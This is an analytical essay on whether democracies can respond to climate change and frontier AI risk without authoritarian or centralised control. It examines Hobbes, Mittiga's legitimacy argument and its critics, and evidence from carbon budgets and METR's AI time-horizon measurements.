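# Can democracies act decisively on AI and climate without centralised control?

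## Why climate change and AI raise the question of central control

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet, which people cause mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. The carbon dioxide (CO2) from these fuels builds up in the air and traps heat. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly all governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C, but they are not on course to do so. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. The projection falls to 2.6°C if governments also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, and to 1.9°C if they keep every promise they have announced. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) puts warming under current policies at 2.8°C. In its latest annual assessment, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*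 (2026), UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer problem, and people agree less about it. The concern is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models. Many researchers and officials fear that later versions could help people make weapons, or could act in ways their makers cannot correct. Others think these fears are exaggerated.

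Climate change and AI both seem to require many actors to take costly action soon. Democracies divide power among legislatures, courts, parties and regions, which take time to agree. Some people therefore argue that only a strong central authority can act early enough and on a large enough scale to change the outcome. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by central authority.

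### Strong government, central control, emergency powers and authoritarian rule

A strong government can make decisions and carry them out. It collects the taxes it levies, and factories obey its rules. It may still lose in court or at the next election.

Centralised control exists where one body can decide a matter and others cannot readily check or overrule it. This can happen even in a democracy. For example, a central bank that sets interest rates without asking parliament has something close to centralised control over those rates, though parliament could eventually rewrite the bank's charter.

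Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use for a limited time when ordinary law cannot meet a threat. Legal systems differ on what counts as an emergency. This report follows the political theorist Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, in using "authoritarian power" to mean power that restricts rights, bypasses democratic procedure and is concentrated in the executive.

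Any of these can exist without the others. When a parliament passes a high carbon tax and the tax office enforces it, the government is acting strongly, even if nothing else on the list is present. A ruler who jails critics may be unable to stop illegal logging in a distant province. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many liberal democracies restricted movement and association under emergency powers and later lifted the restrictions. If they had kept the restrictions indefinitely, with no vote or court able to end them, the same measures would have become authoritarian rule.

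The distinctions matter because arguments about climate and AI often ignore them. Someone may show that a government must be able to compel polluters, which is fairly easy, and then conclude that nobody should be able to stop the government, which is much harder to show.

### The collective action problem

The usual reason for wanting a central authority is the collective action problem, in which everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each party does better by leaving the effort to others.

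Suppose there are ten equal countries. Each can pay 3 for a measure, such as closing its coal plants, that gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. A country that acts alone pays 3 and gets 1 back, a loss of 2. If all ten act, each pays 3 and receives 10, a gain of 7. Every country would prefer that to nobody acting, which leaves each with 0.

Yet no country has a reason of its own to act, whatever it expects the others to do. If *k* other countries act, a country that joins them ends up with *k* + 1 − 3, or *k* − 2, while one that stays out ends up with *k*, so staying out is always better by 2. When nine act, for example, the tenth gains 9 while each of the nine gains 6. If each country follows its own interest, none of them acts.

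No country in the example is acting out of malice. Every country already knows the benefits, so more information about them would not help. A promise does not help much either if a country can break it without penalty, because breaking it is still worth 2.

The example leaves out that countries differ in size, wealth and exposure to harm, and that some measures pay for themselves. Solar power that is cheaper than coal, for instance, is worth installing whatever other countries do. Countries also deal with each other year after year, so each can base its effort on what the others did before. But the problem remains where acting costs a country more than its own share of the benefit.

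### Hobbes's solution

The classic answer comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) was about civil order. Hobbes asked how people can live in peace if each has reason to strike first. His solution was a sovereign with the power to compel everyone. Once people know that the sovereign will force others to keep the peace, it is no longer foolish to keep it themselves.

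Hobbes wanted the sovereign's power to be absolute because, as Mittiga explains, he thought that the greater the power, the more stable the protection it could give. He granted that unchecked rulers may persecute the innocent, but held that the alternative, "perpetual war of every man against his neighbour", was much worse. He said little about who decides whether the sovereign is in fact protecting people. He thought only a greater power could check the sovereign, and in places he suggested that this might be God alone.

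This appeals to people worried about climate change or AI because, if survival is at stake, a bad ruler can look like the smaller evil. Mittiga builds a modern argument about legitimacy partly on this thought. The scale of the problems adds to the appeal. In *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2023) discusses climate and AI together and observes that a planetary problem seems to need a planetary solution. He imagines a "Green Leviathan", an AI that governs humanity for the good of the planet. He calls the scenario science fiction and uses it to illustrate an apparent dilemma in which the climate gets worse if governments leave people alone, but coercing or manipulating people enough to fix it may destroy freedom.

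With AI, the temptation to centralise control has more to do with speed. Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, begins her post *The 30-Day problem* with a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that required new AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. She describes a worry about a "democracy speed gap", in which China's government can decide on a deployment on Monday and have it running nationwide by Friday, while a democratic government works through privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight. She replies that haste can also do harm, citing China's COVID-tracking apps, whose false positives trapped millions of people in lockdowns without an effective way to challenge them. But both of her examples concern how quickly a state can *use* AI, and a government's ability to deploy a system in a week doesn't show that it would hold one back.

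Hobbes's sovereign is an answer to free-riding, which is a separate complaint from slowness. But Hobbes gave the sovereign more power than free-riding requires. In the example with ten countries, a fine of more than 2 for staying out makes joining the better choice, whatever the others do. A body that could levy that fine, under rules the ten had agreed and with a court to hear appeals, would be enough, even if it had no power to control the press or cancel elections.

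Central control within a country also does nothing about free-riding between countries. Suppose that one of the ten countries becomes a dictatorship. Its costs and benefits stay the same, so its dictator loses 2 by acting alone, just as its parliament did. A dictator might care more or less about the distant future than voters do, but the other countries could still free-ride. Applying Hobbes's argument consistently to the climate would require a world sovereign, not just a decisive national leader. The political economist Elinor Ostrom went further and denied that such problems always need a single ruler.

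### How the two problems differ

Climate and AI fit the ten-country example only up to a point.

Every country emits CO2. China, the largest source, produces 32% of the fossil total, according to *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the annual accounting by the Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists. The scientists expect fossil emissions in 2026 to fall by 0.9% in China, 1.3% in the United States and 1.5% in the European Union, and to rise by 4.4% in India. No authority could cut global emissions deeply without changing power stations, farms and cars almost everywhere. Frontier AI, by contrast, comes from a handful of companies in a few countries, which makes central control more feasible, but also ordinary regulation and negotiated agreement.

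A single holdout may also matter more in AI than in climate policy. If nine of the ten countries close their coal plants, they get nine tenths of the benefit. With some AI risks, such as a model that helps its users make a pathogen, one developer who ignores the rules might undo most of what the others achieved by following them. For risks of this kind, the case for controlling everyone is stronger than it is for climate. How many AI risks are like this is disputed.

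AI also changes faster than the climate problem does. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. CO2 accumulates steadily in the air, and its concentration is now 54% above the pre-industrial level. A climate law from five years ago still addresses much the same problem, whereas AI companies may replace their leading models several times while a legislature debates a single bill.

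Climate change and AI probably differ most in how well they can be measured. Scientists estimate emissions from records of fuel, cement and land use, and outsiders can check the work. The errors are modest and public. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions in 2026, within a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence, the report adds, had several plausible interpretations. A central authority with legal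 power to demand documents could get past the redactions, but it would still have to decide what the documents meant.

Global warming can be reversed, but some of its effects may not be. Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7°C and returns below 1.5°C. UNEP's comparable path requires governments to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their current plans would deliver only 11 to 15%. Machines and other new methods for removing CO2 from the air offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions each year. Changes to ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral may be irreversible even if temperatures fall.

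An AI company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that it has published for download, because copies will survive elsewhere. People worry most about a system that its makers can no longer correct. This would by definition be hard to reverse, but there has been no case from which to judge how likely it is.

### What two years' delay costs

Suppose that governments put off decisive action for two years.

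The Global Carbon Project expects total CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and land use to be 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. It estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C. Two more years at the present rate would use 86.6 billion tonnes, or about 58% of this remaining carbon budget, and the rest would last less than 18 months at the same rate.

Waiting two years adds 86.6 billion tonnes to total emissions if governments later carry out the same programme they would have begun today. Emissions would not drop to zero under immediate action either, but the delay makes every year's cuts arrive two years late, so the total grows by exactly two years of emissions at today's rate. The increase is smaller if governments cut faster later to make up for lost time, and larger if companies build new coal plants in the meantime.

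The effect of delay looks smaller when measured in degrees. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming (Eco-Business, *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*). Two years would therefore add roughly 0.04°C, a small part of 2.7°C. But delays add up, and according to Climate Action Tracker, collective climate action has essentially stalled for five years running.

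METR's "time horizon" is the nearest thing to a common yardstick for AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as how long humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and tested models on the same tasks. At that point, the long-run trend was a doubling every six to seven months. More recent growth looks faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on METR's plot double every four months, and that a November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities relevant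 to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times during a two-year delay and end up 64 times as long. Where a model could manage a task that takes a person one working day, its successor could manage one that takes about three months. This multiple depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow only elevenfold over the same two years. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied METR's assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, though the horizons changed a great deal. Even a 10% error in the four-month doubling time would put the two-year multiple anywhere between about 44 and 102.

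None of these figures measures danger. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and a member of the original team noted for METR (2026) that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. The researcher also noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

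Performance on test tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

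Above all, physicists can estimate how much warming a given amount of CO2 will cause, but no known formula converts the length of the tasks an AI can complete into harm. A model that can do a month of software work could help attackers or defenders, and the damage would depend on who has access and what safeguards are in place. The effects of delay differ too, because late climate action causes extra emissions, while AI capability would grow anyway unless a law slowed it. Legislators who waited two years would be writing rules for systems quite unlike the ones they first studied, though they would also know more about which of the feared risks were real.

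## The argument that survival can justify authoritarian power

If delay is harmful and democracies keep delaying, one response is to take away their power to decide. Environmental writers have made versions of this argument since the late 1960s, when most of them worried more about population and scarce resources than about CO2. Critics often group them as "eco-authoritarians", though their proposals were quite different.

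### From Hardin to Shearman and Smith

The American ecologist Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described herders who ruin a shared pasture because each suffers only part of the damage from adding an animal. The ten countries face much the same problem. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning taxes, penalties and laws that most of the people affected accept, as they accept laws against robbing banks. That procedure is democratic, but Hardin wanted to use it to limit how many children people have. The political theorist Nomi Lazar and the China scholar Jeremy Wallace (2025), who attack climate authoritarianism in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, cite his subheading "Freedom To Breed Is Intolerable" as a sign of where his ethics leaned. A majority could vote for a law limiting births, which would severely restrict rights without bypassing democratic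 procedure.

In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that environmental limits would force societies to give up industrial growth, and that neither capitalism nor socialism could manage this because both depended on growth. In a hostile review, Kirkus Reviews summarised his alternative to collapse as austerity and the authoritarian government needed to enforce it. According to Liberal Currents' *Liberals of the Anthropocene*, he saw authoritarian planning as a transition to something like the city-states of ancient Greece.

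Heilbroner was partly making a forecast, and he didn't much like it. Replying to critics in The New York Review of Books in April 1974, he said that his book had singled out China as "precisely the form of government that can stop the population flood". He added that the changes would reduce political and intellectual freedom, which he himself would find a very great loss. He hoped to be able to recant in 2000.

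William Ophuls, a former American diplomat, reached a similar view in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977). While still writing the book, he summed up the argument to Mother Earth News with two comparisons. Plato likened society to a ship on a dangerous voyage, which only a competent pilot should steer, while Aristotle likened it to a dinner, at which the diners judge the cook. Ophuls thought scarcity was making society more like Plato's ship again. He expected societies to become much more authoritarian and much less democratic, though without an absolute monarch, and he called the dangers enormous. He would have preferred people to restrain themselves voluntarily.

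Ophuls also made an argument that did not depend on scarcity. He said nuclear technology was too dangerous for the bargaining and muddle of ordinary politics, and would give a small group of engineers the final say. This argument applies to AI more easily than his argument about resources does. But he acknowledged that citizens might accept less electricity to keep the power to decide.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people have an ethical duty to act so that genuine human life can continue, and that when forecasts conflict they should give more weight to the bad one. He thought a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny might, in some respects, impose sacrifices more easily than a democracy could. He made this point while comparing political systems and did not offer a plan for a tyranny.

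In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), the Australian physician David Shearman and the philosopher Joseph Wayne Smith proposed replacing liberal democracy with rule by specially educated experts. Their models included Plato's guardians and Singapore.

### Mittiga's argument

Mittiga's article, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, is more careful than most work in this tradition. Mittiga asks whether authoritarian power could ever be legitimate, which is a different question from whether it would produce good climate policy.

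The argument starts from what Mittiga calls *foundational legitimacy*. A government has it if it can and does protect its citizens, and if it has, or people at least believe it has, the power to keep doing so. Protecting them includes ensuring steady access to food, water and shelter, helping after disasters, and preventing avoidable catastrophes. On this view, a government that fails to do this is not legitimate, even if its citizens elected it fairly.

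Mittiga argues that in ordinary times a government must do more than keep people safe to be legitimate. This view departs from Hobbes and follows the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called order the "first" question of politics because a society has to settle it before it can settle the others. Once people are safe, they also expect the government to use its power in ways they can accept. A government that does so has *contingent legitimacy*.

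Mittiga calls this kind of legitimacy contingent because its standards change. Many people now expect elections and equal rights, but in the 17th century Robert Filmer argued that rulers were legitimate if they could trace their descent from Adam. People also relax their standards in emergencies. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the American Civil War, and many democracies postponed elections during the COVID-19 pandemic.

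Standards have varied, but that does not show that they are all equally good. Someone who thinks that slavery wronged people in ancient Athens, whatever the Athenians believed, will not accept that rights depend on what a society values. But the argument can still hold, because even someone who believes in universal rights may accept that an emergency can override some of them.

When safety and acceptability conflict, Mittiga puts safety first because, he argues, people must be alive to live well. He considers the American revolutionary Patrick Henry, who asked for liberty or death, but argues that Henry was refusing to give up his freedom for an artificial peace and was not facing a real threat to everyone's survival.

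This step supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because most safety measures don't prevent a society from collapsing. A measure that would prevent collapse has a strong claim to priority, since democracy would collapse with the society. But a permanent night-time curfew would prevent some murders and road deaths, and hardly anyone thinks that this would make it legitimate. Even if safety in general is a precondition of democracy, it doesn't follow that every gain in safety outranks every loss of democracy. Mittiga's priority is therefore plausible only as a rule about catastrophes, and whether it applies to climate change depends largely on how bad climate change will be.

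Mittiga thinks climate change is, or may very soon become, bad enough to justify authoritarian power. He describes an "emergency of effects" (the hunger, drought, displacement and conflict that warming brings) and an "emergency of action" (the short time left to prevent the worst of them). Some of his figures look too high. He cites a World Bank warning that the world was on track for 4°C of warming by 2100, whereas Climate Action Tracker now projects 2.7°C under current policies. He also writes that global emissions must fall 80% by 2030 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The 2018 report of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the cut needed by then at about 45% below 2010 levels for CO2.

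The danger remains serious after both corrections. Mittiga also quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who estimated that 2 to 3°C of warming would kill an extra 165,000 to 250,000 children a year in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The current warming projection is well inside that 2 to 3°C range.

Mittiga therefore concludes that if democratic procedures or individual rights obstruct the action that safety requires, governments may legitimately relax or suspend them until the threat has passed, and that legitimacy may even require this.

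### His limits, and the restrictions he discusses

Mittiga borrows three limits from writing on just war and political violence:

- **Necessity.** No other workable option remains for responding at the speed or scale required.
- **Reasonable chance of success.** The powers must be likely enough to overcome the crisis.
- **Proportionality.** The government may use the powers only as far as the crisis requires, and only in matters relevant to it.

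Mittiga adds that governments may observe other checks, such as the Roman Senate's regular review of a dictator's powers. He says Chile's government failed his tests in 2019, when it answered protests over a metro fare rise with soldiers and extreme curfews. In his view, these measures were not legitimate because the government's own violence was the main source of the danger and it could have tried talks, social reforms or an apology.

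He discusses a wide range of climate restrictions. Governments might make people eat less meat, censor climate denial in the media, or nationalise and close energy and farming companies. They might also bar candidates who have a history of climate denial or significant ties to polluting industries, or set up bodies that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes.

Some of these are familiar powers of a democratic state. A parliament can tax beef or buy out a coal company, and voters can elect another parliament to undo it. Barring candidates and overturning referendums are more dangerous, because citizens would need candidates and votes to oppose the other measures.

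Mittiga calls the argument a warning, not an endorsement. He says that people who don't want authoritarian power to become legitimate should do all they can to prevent the emergencies that only such power could resolve. His argument still implies that the power is legitimate if his conditions hold, however much anyone regrets it.

### Who decides that safety has failed?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply. He thought liberal democracy had no one who could make that decision. Mittiga replies that almost every state now has legal provisions for emergency rule. Even Germany has them, although a similar power in its Weimar constitution gave the Nazis a legal route to dictatorship.

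From this we know who may declare an emergency, but not who checks whether they are right. If the executive alone judges that, it is deciding whether to enlarge its own power. If a court or parliament can overrule it, control is no longer fully centralised, and much of democracy is still working. Mittiga's definition is also a problem because it counts people's *belief* in a government's protective power towards foundational legitimacy, and a government that censors the press has ways of producing that belief.

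The eco-authoritarian tradition gives little reason to think experts are better judges of the future. Ophuls told Mother Earth News that the United States would probably have a thousand breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, along its coasts by 1999. In 1999 it had no commercial ones. Admirers of authoritarian governments can also be badly wrong about the present. In a letter that Heilbroner answered in The New York Review of Books, the historian L.S. Stavrianos wrote that China had eliminated malnutrition. It had not, and about 15 years earlier tens of millions of people had died there in a famine whose scale the government concealed.

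Climate scientists have a much better record. But Mittiga's necessity test also depends on predicting whether parliaments will act in time, which climate models cannot do.

There is also no scientific forecast for AI. A government that claimed emergency powers over AI would be asking citizens to trust its reading of evidence that is often ambiguous and largely secret, like the evidence METR saw at Anthropic.

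### Does the argument license anything now?

Mittiga says governments should take the necessary climate action without infringing rights or democratic procedures if they can. The argument can therefore justify authoritarian power only if someone shows that they can't.

Lazar and Wallace think nobody can show that climate change requires authoritarian power, because there is time to make laws. They also deny that climate change is an emergency in the legal sense, which Mittiga disputes. Lazar and Wallace argue that people who want to set normal government aside actually believe that democracy will not deal with climate change, not that it cannot, and they call this a refusal of democracy.

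Mittiga had already raised the awkward case of a majority that democratically decides not to deal with a threat to everyone's existence. A family whose house has flooded suffers the same harm whether parliament was unable or unwilling to act, but the distinction matters greatly for who may overrule parliament. Counting unwillingness as necessity would let any minority that is confident enough of its forecast claim a right to govern. Otherwise, the argument justifies very little authoritarian power in a country whose parliament can still pass laws.

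The requirement of success is at least as hard to meet. Lazar and Wallace point out that because climate change is global, no single state could justify authoritarian rule as necessary unless the other key states took the same route. Like the dictator among the ten countries, a ruler who cut one country's emissions to zero by decree would take away its citizens' rights and still leave them facing the effects of other countries' emissions. Even China could not protect its people by acting alone. And since foundational legitimacy concerns a government's own citizens, the deaths that Stern estimated in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa do not give a rich polluter this kind of reason to suspend anyone's rights, however strong its other moral reasons to cut emissions.

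The argument is stronger for disasters that climate change helps to cause. A government that orders people out of the path of a fire, or rations water during a drought, protects its own citizens directly and can lift the restrictions afterwards. Emergency laws in many democracies already allow such measures.

AI is different again, because one government might remove much of the danger by closing or taking over the frontier AI companies on its territory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a parallel argument that some future technology might be so destructive that only very strong global control could contain it. But ordinary laws can also apply to frontier AI companies, so it is harder to show that only authoritarian power would work.

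### Can a future threat remove legitimacy today?

Mittiga's definition of foundational legitimacy takes future threats into account. He says that a government so exposed to them that it could plausibly fail to protect its citizens appears to lack legitimacy already. He infers that governments which do not take adequate climate action are illegitimate, whatever their democratic virtues.

Very few governments would meet this standard, since their current plans fall far short of the emissions cuts in UNEP's pathway. Dictatorships would also be illegitimate under it, so it gives no reason to prefer them. Mittiga holds that even a fully authoritarian regime with an admirable climate policy would not be legitimate on that ground alone, at least while liberal institutions can survive in some areas of life.

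The word "plausibly" is also very broad. Many researchers think it plausible that a future AI system could escape its makers' control, and on a strict reading any government unprepared for that would be illegitimate. Mittiga's milder version is easier to believe. It requires only that a government not actively undermine its future security, and it treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. A government that subsidises coal while its coasts flood has lost some of its claim to rule. Citizens who agree have a good reason to vote it out, but they need elections to do so.

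If future dangers count against a government now, the dangers of authoritarian power must count too. *Why Climate Action Demands Democracy*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that unchecked power would bring its own risks of catastrophe. Lazar and Wallace ask how power would reach the right hands, and what would keep it there once people with other ideas about humanity's needs tried to seize it. Mittiga recognises part of the problem when he says a legitimate government must not itself be the source of the threat. He applies this to the Chilean government's actions in 2019, but not to what a later ruler might do with powers citizens grant today.

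### Would authoritarian means work?

Mittiga says that whether authoritarian governments get better environmental results is an empirical question outside his subject. That is a fair limit for an article about legitimacy, but it leaves a large gap in the argument. Nobody can tell whether a measure is necessary, or has a reasonable chance of success, without some idea of whether authoritarian power does what its supporters hope.

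He does give examples of democracies obstructing climate policy. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax, a long campaign in the United States fought efficiency standards for lightbulbs, and the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) in France protested against higher fuel taxes. These cases show that publics can block climate measures, but not that a ruler free of elections would adopt them or that local officials would enforce them. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller especially doubts that such a ruler would adopt them, because he finds it implausible that any authoritarian system would be free of special interests and run by neutral technocrats (Mueller 2023).

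Lazar and Wallace accuse Mittiga of alleging authoritarian successes, and add that the research he cites in a footnote favours democracies. In his reply, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), Mittiga denies making the allegation. He says that the few existing studies show no clear advantage for either type of regime, and that corruption or economic development seems to matter more. But Lazar and Wallace's reading had some basis, because his earlier article said that various poorer authoritarian regimes "have been successful in implementing stringent climate policies".

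A detailed comparison of emissions records might settle who is right, but Mittiga's view of the evidence in 2025 already weakens his argument. If no study shows that authoritarian governments do better, nobody can yet say that suspending democracy would have a reasonable chance of succeeding where ordinary politics has failed.

### The objection that the West is not democratic enough

Other critics accept Mittiga's two kinds of legitimacy but think Western states have failed on climate because they have too little democracy. An article on ZNetwork argues that these states are really oligarchies, in which money and corporate media leave ordinary people little power. On this view, they lack contingent legitimacy to begin with.

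The article's best evidence is the *gilets jaunes* protests against a French fuel tax. The tax fell hardest on people who had to drive to work, and the government didn't ask comparable sacrifices of the rich. The protesters' assembly called for action on the ecological crisis, along with better pay and pensions, under the slogan "end of the world, end of the month". So the protests may be better evidence of opposition to an unfair tax than of democratic resistance to climate policy.

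Washington voters' rejection of a carbon tax at the ballot box is harder to explain away, even though oil companies spent heavily against it. The ZNetwork article also measures democracy against an ideal that it says even ancient Athens did not meet. If no real democracy exists, there is no record to show whether one would do better.

The article also claims that climate policy cannot succeed without deep popular consent. Governments and experts could protect the ozone layer largely without the public, through an international treaty called the Montreal Protocol, but nearly every daily choice affects the climate. This seems right about diets and travel but is less convincing about electricity, since a household does not have to change its habits when its supplier replaces coal with wind power.

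### What Mittiga said in 2025

Mittiga has moved close to these critics' position, or perhaps has only made his own clearer. In his 2025 reply, he says that he supports genuine democracy and that authoritarianism cannot be legitimate "except perhaps in the most dire circumstances". He restates his three limits and rejects Lazar and Wallace's suggestion that his remark about limiting reproduction could cover forced abortions and sterilisations. He says he meant contraception, tax incentives, and education and jobs for women.

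He adds that he "plainly" does not want rule by experts or a ban on people with unorthodox climate views holding office. But Lazar and Wallace did not invent these ideas. In the earlier article, he wrote that governments might justifiably impose a climate "litmus-test" on candidates if conditions required it, and he imagined a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" with power to strike down laws. He was discussing these measures, not necessarily advocating them, and he presented the court as an illustration of how standards of legitimacy might change.

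He now favours disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority over climate policy. He calls this politics "more democratic and more authoritarian" because such assemblies might restrict property and privilege in ways some people would find oppressive. But if an assembly of ordinary citizens closed coal mines by majority vote, the decision would not be authoritarian in the sense he used in 2021, however severe it was, because it would not bypass democratic procedure or concentrate power in the executive.

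## The argument that constitutional democracy handles crises better

In a constitutional democracy, voters choose the government, and courts, legislatures and a constitution limit what it can do. Lazar and Wallace argue that this arrangement has practical advantages in a crisis, especially when conditions change quickly. They concede that few people would call democracies' climate record adequate, but claim that authoritarian governments do worse, for reasons that also apply to other kinds of crisis.

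### Bad news has to reach the top

A government can't fix problems it doesn't know about, and officials often have reasons to hide them. Lazar and Wallace think authoritarian rule makes this worse, because leaders silence their critics and manage officials by a few simple numbers. In China after Mao, the most important number was economic growth. Local officials produced growth, but also pollution, waste, hidden debts and false reports.

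China now has modern instruments for measuring air pollution, but officials turn them off when particulates spike, or put them where the air is clean. Some local authorities make up their data. Others cut the power to hold down their emissions figures. This lowers emissions while the power is off, but the power stations are just as dirty when they start up again. A leader in Beijing who sees only the figures can't tell a temporary drop from real progress.

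Officials in democracies also have reasons to hide failures, but many more people can expose them, including journalists, opposition parties and residents with their own air sensors. These people do not normally risk prison for doing so.

This advantage is smaller for AI. Much of the important evidence is inside companies, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed, and outsiders cannot measure the risks of an unreleased model without access to it. A free press can publish what employees reveal, but legislators who want regular information will probably have to require it by law.

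### Leaders who can lose office, and policies they can change

Even a well-informed ruler may not care about failure. Lazar and Wallace argue that public criticism and free elections give leaders an immediate reason to learn from it, and that democratic institutions are flexible enough to change course.

Climate policy will need many such changes, because nobody can be sure in advance what will work. The US Endangered Species Act protects habitats and punishes people who harm listed species, yet between 4 and 26 of those species have gone extinct. A dictator's order to save them would not have guaranteed success either. In an interview on the People Power Politics Podcast, Lazar accused eco-authoritarians of a "temporal fallacy". They judge a dictatorship by the one policy they want from it now, but the regime would still be in power when circumstances changed and the country needed a different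 policy.

But some mistakes are permanent. Lazar and Wallace reply that this is true of all policy, since decisions about traffic and health also lead to deaths. That answer is weak because a government can redesign a road after a fatal crash to protect later drivers, but it can't rebuild an ice sheet, and it may not get a second chance with an AI system that its makers can no longer correct. When a mistake might be impossible to correct, democracy's advantage has to come from open argument before the decision.

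### Local knowledge and consent

Lazar and Wallace's main example of a democracy correcting itself is wildfire policy in the Canadian province of British Columbia. The Tsilhqot'in Nation, an Indigenous people, has legal title to a large part of its traditional territory there. When a fire threatened this land, the authorities ordered people to leave. According to Lazar's account on the podcast, the Tsilhqot'in refused because they had their own fire plan and long experience of fires, and because evacuees often ended up in culturally inappropriate conditions. Police moved in to force them out, and the standoff almost became violent. (Lazar and Wallace date these events to 2015, but the report they cite is about the 2017 fires.)

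The Tsilhqot'in pressed the province to account for what had happened, which helped lead to a new emergency management law. The law encourages First Nations, municipalities, regions and the province to plan and rehearse together, with each doing what it does best. Local people might run an evacuation or manage fire in a nearby patch of forest, while the province moves supplies where people need them most. Because they settle most of their disagreements before the fire season, they can act quickly once a fire starts without giving up deliberation.

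This story is evidence that people whom a democracy has treated badly can refuse, bargain and get the law changed. It is little evidence that democracies listen, because it begins with a democratic government ignoring local expertise and sending in the police. It also does not show whether the new law makes anyone safer. Lazar said in the interview that the model was still being prepared and had not yet been tested in practice.

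Winning consent also takes time, and democracies have many *veto points*, such as a second chamber, a court or a planning board, where somebody can block a decision. Clean energy projects are especially vulnerable to being blocked because their benefits are spread around the world while much of the burden falls on the host community. Wallace (2025), in *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?*, grants that China's government may be better than the American one at getting transmission lines built.

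Lazar and Wallace answer that removing a veto point may not remove the delay. If a government abolishes public council meetings, residents will take their complaints to backlogged courts, and other towns will look for new ways to stall the next project. They give no figures to show that these delays would outweigh the time saved. They also acknowledge the argument that people who speak at council meetings rarely represent their community. A national parliament that overrules a town council may speed up a project without making the country less democratic.

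Vetoes are also only one cause of delay. Decarbonisation means replacing about a billion machines, as Wallace said on the podcast, and no dictator can do that instantly. He also thinks putting thousands of coal miners out of work is not much easier politically in China than in India or the United States. Veto points can also protect a good policy once it exists, because a new government has to get any repeal past the same chambers and courts.

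### Why losers accept defeat

People who agree that climate change is urgent still disagree about nuclear power, economic growth and much else. In a democracy, those who lose can try again at the next election or challenge a decision in court. Lazar and Wallace argue that this keeps the struggle for power peaceful. If one ruler's decisions were final, each faction would have far more reason to seize power and use violence to keep it.

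The drawback is that the losers may later win and undo the policy. Wallace himself notes that American voters returned a climate denier to the presidency in 2024. Lazar and Wallace respond that policies last when they have broad support, and that imposed ones are fragile. That is plausible over decades, but it offers little help to a government that has to cut emissions by 2035 and expects to lose the next election.

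### Famine

Famine is the best-known test of whether elections and a free press save lives. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Sen thought famines were easy to prevent because a government can create jobs that give the poorest people enough income to buy food. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and newspapers has to make the effort.

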